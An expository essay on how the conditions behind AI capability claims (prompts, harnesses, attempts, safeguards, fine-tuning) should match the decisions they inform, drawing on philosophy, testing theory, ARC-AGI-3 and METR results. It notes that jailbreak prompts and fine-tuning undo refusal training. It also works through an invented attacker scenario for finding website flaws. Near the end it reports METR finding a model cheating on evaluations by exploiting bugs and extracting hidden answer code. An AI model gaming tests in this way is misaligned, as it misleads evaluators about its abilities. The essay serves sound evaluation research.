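# Matching the conditions behind an AI capability claim to the decision it informs

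## What does it mean to say that an AI system can do something?

A capability claim states that an AI system can or cannot do a particular task. Examples are "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam" and "this chatbot cannot help anyone build a weapon". Researchers make such claims when comparing systems, companies make them when selling products, and economists rely on them when estimating which jobs software might change. Some laws and developers' policies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they require some action.

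Whether a capability claim is true depends on both the model and the conditions of the claim. These conditions are who uses the model, how they word their requests, the tools and computation available, the number of attempts, any modifications to the model, the restrictions around it and how the tester scores the result. Two people can run the same model under different conditions, get opposite results and both report them accurately. Philosophers and linguists found the same difficulty in the ordinary word "can" long before language models existed, and their account of it applies to AI with few changes.

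### "Can" is relative to a set of facts

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, the philosopher David Lewis (1976) illustrated how whether someone can do something depends on which facts are considered. An ape cannot speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule that out. Lewis's own larynx and nervous system did not, so relative to those facts he could speak Finnish. But he warned his readers not to take him to Helsinki as their interpreter, because he had never learned the language and so could not speak it relative to the facts about both his anatomy and his training.

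Lewis argued that something "can" happen when it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts. He applied this to a puzzle about Tim, a time traveller who goes back to 1920 and lies in wait the next year to shoot his own grandfather. Tim can kill him, given his good rifle, plenty of practice and clear line of fire, but he can't once we also count the fact that his grandfather died in bed in 1957. Lewis accepted both statements, each relative to its own set of facts. He thought the mistake was to waver between the two sets and then announce a contradiction. Replacing "can" with "is able to", "has the capacity to" or "has the capability to" doesn't help, because these phrases shift with context in the same way.

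The linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, built a general theory on the same idea. On her account, "must" and "can" are always relative to a body of premises. Something must be so if it follows from the premises, and it can be so if it is compatible with them. Speakers often leave the premises unstated, but they can introduce them with "in view of". Menéndez-Benito (2007), in lecture notes on Kratzer's work, gives the examples of John, who must go to jail in view of what the law provides and must sneeze in view of the present state of his nose. The phrase about the law would be redundant if "must" had a separate legal meaning, but it isn't redundant. So "must" has one meaning that leaves the premises open, and the "in view of" phrase or the context supplies them. To understand a claim that a model can do something, a reader therefore needs to know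 which premises the claim is relative to.

On this account, adding facts to a list can only remove possibilities, because anything compatible with the longer list is also compatible with the shorter one. Giving a web browser to a model that failed a research task can make success possible because it replaces a fact on the list (the model has no browser) instead of adding one. Much of the disagreement over what AI systems can do comes from unstated replacements of this kind.

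Garrett (2026) objects to this account in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*. Garrett takes "compatible" to mean logically compatible and argues that Lewis then gets his own example wrong, because no law of logic prevents a man who has never studied Finnish from speaking it. This is a fair complaint about the wording, and the natural repair is to count ordinary regularities about how people come to speak languages among the facts. But those regularities make speaking Finnish untaught very improbable rather than strictly impossible, which suggests that the analysis leaves out how often success would occur. People who test AI systems run them and count successes rather than check for logical compatibility.

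### General ability, specific ability and degrees of ability

Philosophers of action draw a related distinction between general and specific abilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates with a tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a ball and a racquet, and nothing prevents her from serving, she has the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she still has the general ability, since she has trained for years and served many times, but she lacks the specific one.

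A model that has no way to run the code it writes is a little like the player without a racquet. It may have the general ability but lack the specific ability in that product at that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal constitution, from wide abilities, which depend on its surroundings as well. Two identical copies of a model in different products therefore have the same narrow abilities but may have very different wide ones.

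Abilities also come in degrees, as the philosopher Romy Jaster stresses in *Agents' Abilities* (2020). In her example, someone who has driven a car once or twice is asked whether she can drive. She may truthfully say yes if a car needs moving across an empty car park, and no if it has to cross a crowded city. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the second requires more of it, so context sets a threshold of skill as well as a list of facts.

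Jaster measures degrees of ability by the quality of the performance and by its reliability. A forecaster who is right nine times in ten is better than one who is right half the time. Her theory is that an agent has an ability when they succeed in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to act. "Sufficient" and "relevant" both depend on context. A single success therefore shows little. Anyone can roll a six with a fair die in the thin sense that it sometimes happens, but they can't do it reliably.

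### Where the model stops and the conditions begin

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this tradition to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The tradition mostly concerns agents, and they don't claim that models are agents. They point out that people already use "can" for things that plainly aren't agents, as in "an asteroid can cause a mass extinction."

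The first question is what the thing with the capability is. A language model is, at its core, a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that could come next. The function does not read or write text on its own. A tokenizer first turns text into tokens, and after the function returns its scores, an inference procedure turns them into probabilities and picks a token using a sampling rule that may involve chance. Commercial products add further layers, such as instructions inserted before the user's first message, filters on inputs and outputs, and outside programs that act on the model's output.

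Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function alone and treat everything else as background conditions. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. A feature that is the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model, and when developers build elaborate chains of model calls, it may make sense to call the result a new model. The boundary can reasonably go in several places, as long as it stays the same throughout an argument.

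The prompt is also one of the conditions behind a capability claim. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a query, such as the pair of numbers 23 and 34, from the input a tester builds from it, such as "What is 23 + 34?" A tester can build many inputs from one query, and the same model can respond very differently to them.

Other conditions that come up often are the harness, inference compute and safeguards. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so it can run a program, read the error message and try again. Some sources call it a scaffold, though Harding and Sharadin use "scaffolding" more broadly, for everything around the core function. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, often counted in tokens or dollars. Safeguards restrict what users can obtain from a model. They consist of training it to refuse some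 requests, filtering, monitoring and limiting access.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen data or tasks, changes the core function, so Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a second model. They add that if very little extra training brings out a skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. For many practical questions, though, listing fine-tuning among the conditions is more useful, because the customer or attacker who does the training starts from the original model.

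### Why success under some conditions is not enough

In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a man called Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries, but he gets them wrong in a dim room or when distracted. Cognitive scientists would say that his performance has suffered but his competence is unchanged. Language models show the same gap between competence and performance on a larger scale. Results on many tasks improve when the prompt includes a few solved examples or leads the model to write out intermediate steps. "Jailbreak" prompts draw out answers that a model would normally refuse to give. Changing how text is split into tokens has also raised scores on a set of abstract puzzles.

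Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. Under-elicitation is testing with less elicitation than the relevant users or attackers would apply, which produces a result that is too low for the decision at hand. It is always a concern with a null result, where the capability or harm being tested for did not appear.

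Harding and Sharadin argue that a common definition of what a model can do is too loose. They think most practitioners roughly take a model to be able to do a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds, so one bad performance doesn't show that it can't. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but this isn't evidence that it can add. Although one correct answer isn't reliable success, a tester could make the success reliable by writing the right answer into every prompt. The model would then get a perfect score in addition by copying.

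Real tests have gone wrong in less obvious ways. Harding and Sharadin describe work on BERT, an earlier language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Three crude rules of thumb explained most of its success, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a published set of cause-and-effect questions, so its answers were poor evidence of causal reasoning.

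Harding and Sharadin address this with a conditional definition. They say a model can do a task when there are some background conditions under which, reliably across queries, its output succeeds at the task if that output is best explained by its being directed at the task. As shorthand, they say that the model succeeds when it "tries", but they don't mean that it has a will or an inner life.

They propose a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. If the model is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and writing "plus" instead of the symbol should not. The instruction to output 57 fails the first half of this test. An instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 may also yield 57, but it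 fails the second half because its output can change when the sum doesn't.

To evaluate a model, then, the tester runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that don't count as attempts, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds in the rest under at least one of those sets. If few outputs count as attempts, the evidence is weak.

The definition is most useful for models that refuse. Developers commonly train models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, which makes outputs such as hate speech far less frequent. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly lowers how often a model tries, without changing how often it succeeds when it does try. They point out that a modest amount of further fine-tuning can undo the training and that suitable prompts get around it. If they are right, a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks a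 capability. Similarly, a model behind a perfect output filter would keep its general ability to produce the harmful text, but the deployed system would lack the specific ability to deliver it.

Harding and Sharadin concede that their analysis has trouble with some cases. If training worked so well that a model never attempted some task under any prompt, most people would say that the capability had gone, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They point to an amendment that counts only actions practically available to the model. The behavioural test also breaks down for tasks like translation, where almost any change to the input matters. Behaviour alone never fully settles what best explains an output, so researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings.

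The definition is of limited use to someone making a decision, because a model can meet it by succeeding under *some* conditions, while a hospital choosing software wants to know about the conditions in its own wards. Harding and Sharadin allow for this with what they call deployment-specific ability. To assess it, the tester uses queries like those the model will receive in practice, holds fixed whatever the developer has fixed, and varies only what users can vary. Memorisation that doesn't amount to a general ability may then be enough for a deployment-specific one. If Kevin has memorised every vase that a particular auctioneer will ever show him, he can't detect forgeries in general, but he can do the job for that auctioneer.

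### What the model can do and what a user can do with it

"The model can do X" and "a user can do X with the model" are different claims, and either can be true without the other. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a model might be unable to create malware even though inexperienced programmers can create malware using it. The model might explain an error message or fill in a routine the programmers couldn't have written, while they plan and assemble the program themselves.

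Conversely, a model may be able to write a sound legal brief under a long and careful prompt that few customers would think to write. Safeguards may also stop every user from getting something that the model itself could produce. A test of a model working alone therefore doesn't settle what people can do with it, whether the model passes or fails. Harding and Sharadin leave the relation between the two kinds of claim to separate work.

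### The full form of a capability claim

Written out in full, a capability claim says that *system S, under conditions C, does task T at success rate r*.

S stands for a particular version of a model, together with anything the speaker has chosen to treat as part of it. C stands for everything else that affects the result, including the user, so the same form can express both kinds of claim about malware. In one, C includes an automated harness but no human help, and in the other it includes an inexperienced programmer working with the same model.

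T has to include a standard of success. Kevin's record with Yuan dynasty vases is evidence about how he would do with Ming vases only if the two are similar enough. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, has the same weakness when its questions differ from the ones users will ask. The scoring rule can also mislead. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates because it had begun to format its code in a way the scoring couldn't handle.

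The rate r means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, or about 40 percent for ten attempts and 92 percent for fifty. These higher figures are useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given endless attempts, that program would produce any given text, and a perfect judge could pick it out. C should therefore include both the number of attempts and the means of checking them.

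In everyday speech, "can" leaves out most of this. It means that r is high enough, and how high that is depends on context, as with the driver in the car park. For some harmful outputs, a single occurrence may be too many. "Cannot" is a stronger claim because it means that r stays below the threshold across a range of conditions, and it conveys little unless the speaker gives that range.

The sentence "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam" gives S and T but omits C and r. It doesn't specify what the prompts looked like, whether the model could look things up, how many attempts it had or who marked the essays. A law professor, a legal software company and a client without a lawyer could each supply the missing details differently, depending on what they needed to decide.

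## How does a decision determine which conditions matter?

The law professor may want to know which of two models is better, so the conditions must be fair to both. The software company needs to know what its engineers could build, and the client without a lawyer needs to know what happens when an ordinary person types in a question. Researchers in educational and psychological testing faced the same problem with exam scores, and their answer also suits AI.

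### Validity belongs to a use of a score

Testing specialists call a score valid when it is good evidence for what people conclude from it. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* (2011), the common view in the first half of the twentieth century was that a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The professional standards quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) instead define validity as how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. Under this definition, a mathematics exam can be valid for choosing a student's next course and invalid for judging the teacher, even though the questions and marking are the same.

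Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, gives an example that applies well to AI. Suppose an exam in some subject uses difficult prose. Weak readers will score lower than their knowledge of the subject warrants, which distorts the scores as a measure of that knowledge. But if an employer uses the exam to predict performance in a job that requires both the knowledge and the reading, the scores should reflect reading ability too.

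The decision determines whose prompting skill matters. When novices write vague requests and get poor results from a model, their success rate underestimates what an expert attacker could do with it. But a company about to give the model to those novices needs to include their vague requests in what it measures.

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, the testing theorist Michael Kane (2013) recommends checking whether a score supports a conclusion by listing each inference between the test responses and the conclusion, along with its assumptions, and asking whether they are plausible. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply this approach to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They write M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only in combination with further assumptions A. Their procedure is to define the inference, specify the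 assumptions, look for evidence for and against them, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

Freiesleben and Zezulka assess ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Reported error rates fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015. When other researchers rebuilt the dataset using the original method, the models they retested did about 11 to 14 percent worse, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence of which models classify images better in general, but weak evidence of how many errors a model will make on other images. A researcher tracking progress can therefore rely on the scores, but a buyer who needs to know a model's error rate can't.

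An inference can also fail because of what the test left out. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that a score is evidence only about the parts of the work that someone checked. If the scoring checks that a program runs but not what it did to the computer system, a high score is no evidence that the system is still in good order.

Tests sometimes leave out an entire capability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A regulator worried about losing control of AI systems would learn nothing directly about these capabilities from scores on these questions.

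Even when scores are interpreted correctly, a decision based on them rests on further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, list three: that the rule for turning scores into action reflects the real costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects. An energy company, for example, might reject the weather model with the lowest average error if that model makes rare but very expensive mistakes.

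### From a decision to its conditions

This reasoning leads to a five-step procedure for filling in C and r in a capability claim of the form *system S, under conditions C, does task T at success rate r*.

1. Name the decision. "Understanding the model's hacking skills" isn't a decision, but "whether to publish the model's weights this spring" is. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it.) If no possible test result would change the choice, the test must be for something else. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among large AI developers, describes a similar order of work. Developers first consult experts about how a severe harm could come about, and then design tests around those scenarios.

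2. Name the people whose use of the system the decision depends on. They are often not the people making the decision. A hospital manager buys software that nurses will use, and a developer publishes weights that criminals may download. Some developers name these people in their capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that could help people with "basic technical backgrounds" create and deploy biological or other weapons of mass destruction. A test in which professional virologists use the model wouldn't directly show whether it had reached that threshold.

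3. List the access, skill, money and time these people will have, and over what period. Access might mean a chat window, a programming interface or the weights themselves. Money and time limit the number of attempts and the inference compute. As in Harding and Sharadin's tests of deployment-specific ability, anything the users can't change stays fixed. That can include the prompt, because in some customer service products users only pick from a menu of questions. The period matters because conditions change after the decision. A company can add safeguards to a model it hosts or withdraw it altogether, but it can't recall published weights, so a decision to publish them has to allow for tools and techniques that don't exist yet.

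4. Decide what kind of result matters. It may be the best result that anyone can reach, the usual result, a difference between systems or a guarantee. A guarantee covers every condition in a stated range. A hospital might require an error rate below 1 percent on every ward, however the nurses phrase their questions. This is hard to establish by testing. If a system fails in 1 percent of attempts, there is still about a 5 percent chance that 300 independent tests will turn up no failures, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The tests also cover only the wards and phrasings that someone thought to include.

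5. Set the success rate that matters. It depends on what a success is worth and what a failure costs. Suppose an employee needs an hour to check each answer, and a correct answer saves eight hours of work. The system is then worth using if it succeeds more than one time in eight, or 12.5 percent, provided that the employee catches every wrong answer. A much lower rate may be enough for an attacker. Someone who can try 1,000 targets at little cost will break into about ten of them at a success rate of 1 percent.

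### Four forms of capability claim

The form of a claim depends on the answers to these questions. Let p(c) be the rate at which a model succeeds at a task under conditions c.

For a decision about misuse, the claim is usually about the worst case, which is the highest value of p(c) across the conditions that a specified attacker could realistically reach. The average over attackers' methods matters less, because an attacker who finds a better method will switch to it.

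A tester can never observe this maximum directly, only the best result so far. For example, in the Fragile Families Challenge, one of Freiesleben and Zezulka's case studies, organisers received 160 models that used survey data to predict how the lives of about 4,200 American teenagers had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for whether a household had suffered material hardship and 0.19 for school grades.

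Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that predictions of such outcomes are very likely to be poor with the data typically available, but not that nobody can predict them. Because so many teams worked independently, a lack of variety in their methods probably doesn't explain the low scores. But the dataset had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, and it missed things that mattered. One girl did better at school than the models predicted because of support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded. Likewise, a null result in a misuse test supports a conclusion only about the methods and resources the testers tried. A broader conclusion needs evidence that attackers couldn't do better.

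For a product, the claim is a distribution of p(c) over its future users, whose skill and effort vary (typical-user conditions). An average success rate of 20 percent could mean that every customer succeeds one time in five, or that a fifth of customers nearly always succeed and the rest never do. A buyer would want to know which, particularly if the customers who never succeed all belong to one group.

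The tasks in a product test should also resemble the customers' own. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a model that will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies should be tested on a higher proportion of those reviews. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards refusals, but a product test should count them as failures because the customer still gets no answer. If a model refuses one legitimate request in three and succeeds on 90 percent of the rest, it succeeds on 60 percent of all legitimate requests.

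A scientific comparison needs a difference, such as p(c) for one model minus p(c) for another. The researcher has to control the conditions, either by keeping them the same for both models or by varying them according to a stated rule, because otherwise something other than the models could cause the difference. The absolute level of p(c) matters less, as with the ImageNet rankings.

Differences in performance are also useful in safety work. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative" assessments, in which a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one already judged safe enough to release. It also describes simulations in which one group of novices carries out the steps of an attack with a model and another group does so without it, to measure how much the model helps. A single misuse decision may need both the highest success rate attackers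 can reach with the model and the difference the model makes, because a high success rate is less alarming if attackers do just as well without the model.

A labour forecaster has to project p(c) for a future date, with the models and conditions that employers will have by then. Those conditions include the price of the software, the tools built around it and how well staff have learned to use it. Current results are only a starting point, and the forecaster also has to defend assumptions about how quickly the conditions will change.

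Guarantees fit the four forms above. A promise that no attacker will succeed more than 1 percent of the time limits the maximum, and a promise that every customer will succeed at least 90 percent of the time sets a minimum for the bottom of the distribution.

### One model, four success rates

Suppose a developer has a model that can sometimes find a security flaw in a website and write code that proves the flaw is real. The figures here are invented. When small business owners use the model to check websites, it succeeds in 20 percent of attempts. With expert prompts and a harness that includes security tools, it succeeds in 45 percent. If the testers run the expert version many times on each website and count the best attempt, it succeeds on 70 percent of websites. Fine-tuning the model on past security flaws, again with many attempts, raises this to 85 percent.

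The increase from 45 to 70 percent is smaller than independent attempts would produce. If each attempt had an independent 45 percent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed on 99.7 percent of websites. The model must therefore fail repeatedly on some websites. For example, both figures would result if it never succeeded on 30 percent of websites and succeeded in about 64 percent of attempts on the others. An attacker who cares about one particular website can't count on getting in just by trying more times.

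Four people or groups now have decisions to make about this model.

| Decision | Form of claim | Figure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Should a small firm subscribe to the model to check its own website? | Distribution over users | 20%, and how it varies between users |
| Should the developer publish the weights? | Maximum over reachable conditions | 85% |
| Which of two models is better at finding flaws? | Difference under controlled conditions | Any of the four, if the other model's figure comes from the same conditions |
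| How many junior security testers will employers need in three years? | Projection of future conditions | None as it stands, though 20% and 45% are useful starting points |

If the small firm needs an hour to check each result, and each real flaw saves eight hours of a consultant's time, the model is worth using at a 20 percent success rate. On average, the firm saves 1.6 hours for each hour of checking. But if the seller quotes 85 percent, the firm would expect to save 6.8 hours per attempt and might cancel its contract with the consultant. Its staff would then miss most of the flaws it thinks they are finding.

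The developer would make the opposite mistake by using the firm's figure. Suppose its policy requires stronger protections if a skilled criminal with a modest budget could succeed on half of all websites. Both 20 and 45 percent are below that threshold, so the developer would publish the weights without those protections. But anyone with the weights could fine-tune the model, and a criminal can tell which attempt worked by running the code, so the relevant figure is 85 percent, well above the threshold. If the developer only offered the model through its own website, with no fine-tuning, the figure would be at most 70 percent, and effective safeguards could lower it further.

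The researchers could get the ranking backwards. Suppose a rival company reports that its model succeeds on 60 percent of websites, counting the best of many attempts. The rival's model looks better next to the 45 percent figure and worse next to the 70 percent one. Only the comparison with the 70 percent figure could be fair, and only if the prompts, tools, websites and number of attempts also match.

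The labour forecaster has no ready-made figure. Choosing 20 percent would mean assuming that employers learn nothing and buy no better tools in three years, and choosing 85 percent would mean assuming that they all fine-tune the model and pay for many attempts. A more careful forecaster might suppose that half of employers adopt the expert prompts and tools and do as well with them as the experts did. The average success rate would then be 32.5 percent, even with no change in the model. The forecaster would still have to allow for better models and for the parts of a tester's job that don't involve finding flaws.

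### Objections to tying capability claims to purposes

The decision determines which of the four success rates in the example is relevant, but all four would be true even if nobody had a decision to make. Some readers will object that a capability is a fact about the model, whatever anyone is deciding, and they are partly right for this reason.

Testing theorists have had a similar argument about validity. Some treat it as a feature of the test or its results, for instance because the trait being measured causes the scores. Kane and others treat it as a feature of how people interpret and use the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two accounts are compatible, since the first is about what exists and the second is about what people are justified in inferring. Similarly, a model can have a stable competence while its performance varies with the conditions. Researchers who study how models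 work may care mainly about the competence, but the small firm could know the competence is there and still not know whether its own staff will find any flaws.

Interested parties may also choose the conditions that suit their interests. The developer in the example could quote 85 percent to customers and 20 percent to a regulator, and claim each time to have matched the figure to the audience. Something like this already happens in research, where people can pick the benchmarks on which their own models do best, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note.

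Matching conditions to decisions makes this easier to detect, because it ties the figure to facts that other people can check. A seller who quotes 85 percent is assuming that customers will fine-tune the model, and the customers know whether they will. Settling the conditions before seeing any results also helps. Harding and Sharadin, for example, want testers to register in advance how they will decide which outputs count as attempts.

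Requiring the same conditions for every claim wouldn't remove the problem. Somebody would still have to choose those conditions, and any one of the four figures would mislead at least two of the four decision makers in the example. Matching the conditions to the decision doesn't fully solve the problem either, because facts about attackers are harder to check than facts about customers. A developer that assumes an unskilled attacker can follow all five steps and still get a reassuringly low figure.

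The third objection is that one report has to serve many decisions. Testers often publish before they know who will read their results, and Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the people who use a benchmark typically didn't make it. Testers can't go through the five steps for every reader, but they can publish results for several sets of conditions and describe each set well enough for readers to find the one closest to their own.

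Each decision may not need its own set of conditions, because some results settle several decisions at once. If the model had succeeded on only 2 percent of websites after thorough fine-tuning and many attempts, the developer would have little reason to worry about weaker attackers, and the small firm would know not to subscribe. This reasoning holds only if the strongest conditions include every advantage that the weaker ones offer. If ordinary users were already succeeding on more than half of websites, the developer could skip the fine-tuning test and start work on its protections.

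The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar way to save effort. For models well behind the most advanced ones, a low-effort comparison with an older model is usually enough. If that comparison is inconclusive, developers can test whether the model supplies a particular skill that novices lack and, if it does, run a full simulation of an attack. Cases like the example are hard because 20 percent is below the developer's threshold and 85 percent is above it. Readers then need the figure for their own conditions, or enough detail about the tests to estimate it.

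## What must be held fixed when researchers compare systems?

The simplest way to control the conditions when comparing two models is to give both the same prompts, tools, number of attempts and budget. But a prompt that suits one model can hold another back, so identical conditions may favour one of them. Researchers can instead look for the conditions under which each model does best, putting equal effort into the search for each.

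### Identical conditions or equal effort

Liang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts in HELM, their large 2022 comparison of language models. Harding and Sharadin report that the team decided against "model-specific incantations", although it accepted that other prompts would give better results and might change the ranking. The team saw prompts as part of user behavior and hoped that future models would all respond well to the same ones.

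Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses claims about models with claims about their users. They imagine that Kevin, the vase expert, has a rival, Elyna, who may need to hum show tunes to spot forgeries. Testing both in silence would give them the same conditions but underrate Elyna. Models differ in their design and training data, so the same conditions will probably hinder some more than others. Harding and Sharadin therefore want testers to find the conditions under which each model does best and compare those results.

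Prompts that contain the answers don't count, because the model has to be trying, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, to do the task. They concede that this rule takes work to enforce. For example, if a developer keeps its training data secret, testers need careful experiments to find out whether a model has memorised the answers.

Their proposal doesn't specify how long to search, which can affect which model wins. Suppose that with three different prompts, model A scores 50, 62 and 40 percent, and model B scores 55, 52 and 58 percent. B wins with the first and third prompts, and A wins with the second. With the best prompt for each model, A wins by 62 to 58. But a tester who tries all three prompts on B and only the first on A will report that B wins by 58 to 50.

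Researchers can equalize the search effort by the number of prompts tried, the hours an engineer works or the money spent. None of these measures is perfect, because the engineer may know one model much better than the other, as is usual when a company compares its own model with a competitor's.

Searching for the best prompt also raises scores through luck. If 20 prompts all had a true success rate of 50 percent, and their results were independent, the best would score about 59 percent on a test of 100 questions. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

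The right standard depends on the claim. Identical conditions suit a claim about those conditions, such as "A does better than B in this harness with this budget". They are also cheaper, easier for other researchers to repeat and harder to adjust in one model's favour. The claim that A is simply more capable than B needs equal effort, or evidence that A stays ahead under many different conditions.

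### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, built a plain harness so that it could test every company's models in the same way.

OpenAI criticised this harness in July 2026. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent after two changes. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

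OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. With these settings, the model needed about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and argued that comparisons between models should use them too. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation of the low scores is plausible, and ARC Prize soon found a similar effect with a newer model.

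In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness for about $26,000. In the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction, it scored 99.9 percent for about $19,000. Both runs used the benchmark's "Semi-Private" games.

These were Astra's best scores in each harness, but the first came from the maximum setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, and the second from the "high" setting. At the maximum setting in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 percent, a gap of 35.9 points. At the "low" setting, they were 17.5 and 98.0 percent, a gap of 80.5 points.

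Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter, where every score was between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. The technology news article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from TNW, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. A researcher who had tested effort in only one harness would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about whether it helps.

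ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as tests of different things. Researchers can use the 62.7 percent score to compare Astra with other companies' models under the same minimal interface. The 99.9 percent score shows how well Astra plays with the memory features its developer designed for it. To rank Astra by the equal-effort standard, researchers would have to compare the 99.9 percent score with the scores rival models get using their own developers' features.

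Comparisons with people also depend on the harness. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who had no scratch pad or code interpreter but could remember their thinking from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, a model can do that only by writing a note. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize also ran Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Because the people had no such tools, ARC Prize attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together.

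The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW published it too, before noting that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The 92.1-point gap therefore reflects differences in both model and harness.

To separate the model's effect from the harness's, a researcher needs four results, one for each model in each harness. The widely quoted figures omit Sol in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, moving from Sol to Astra adds 54.9 points, and moving Astra to the Provider Adapter adds another 37.2. But Sol gained only 25 points from OpenAI's settings on the public games. If it gained the same amount here, it would score 32.8 percent, and moving from Sol to Astra would add 67.1 points in the Provider Adapter, compared with 54.9 in the Standard harness. No single share of the gap could then be attributed to the model.

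### What counts as a success

Scoring rules can change a result as much as a harness can. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a measure called a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed at a given rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours.

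*METR Time Horizons*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains how METR calculates a model's 50 percent time horizon. METR runs the model about eight times on each of its software tasks and measures how long people take on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success.

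In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

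| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the figure to compare with METR's results for other models. It supports a claim about the length of tasks Sol can complete while following the rules. It may underestimate what Sol could do if it always followed them, because Sol gets no credit for tasks it cheated on but could have solved honestly.

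The figure of over 270 hours describes how well Sol passes the scoring by any means. That may interest someone who studies cheating, but it doesn't measure software engineering skill. The figure is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated resembles Harding and Sharadin's procedure, which ignores outputs that aren't attempts at the task. This would give a fair estimate if Sol's cheating were unrelated to which tasks it could solve. Here it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the confidence interval is very wide.

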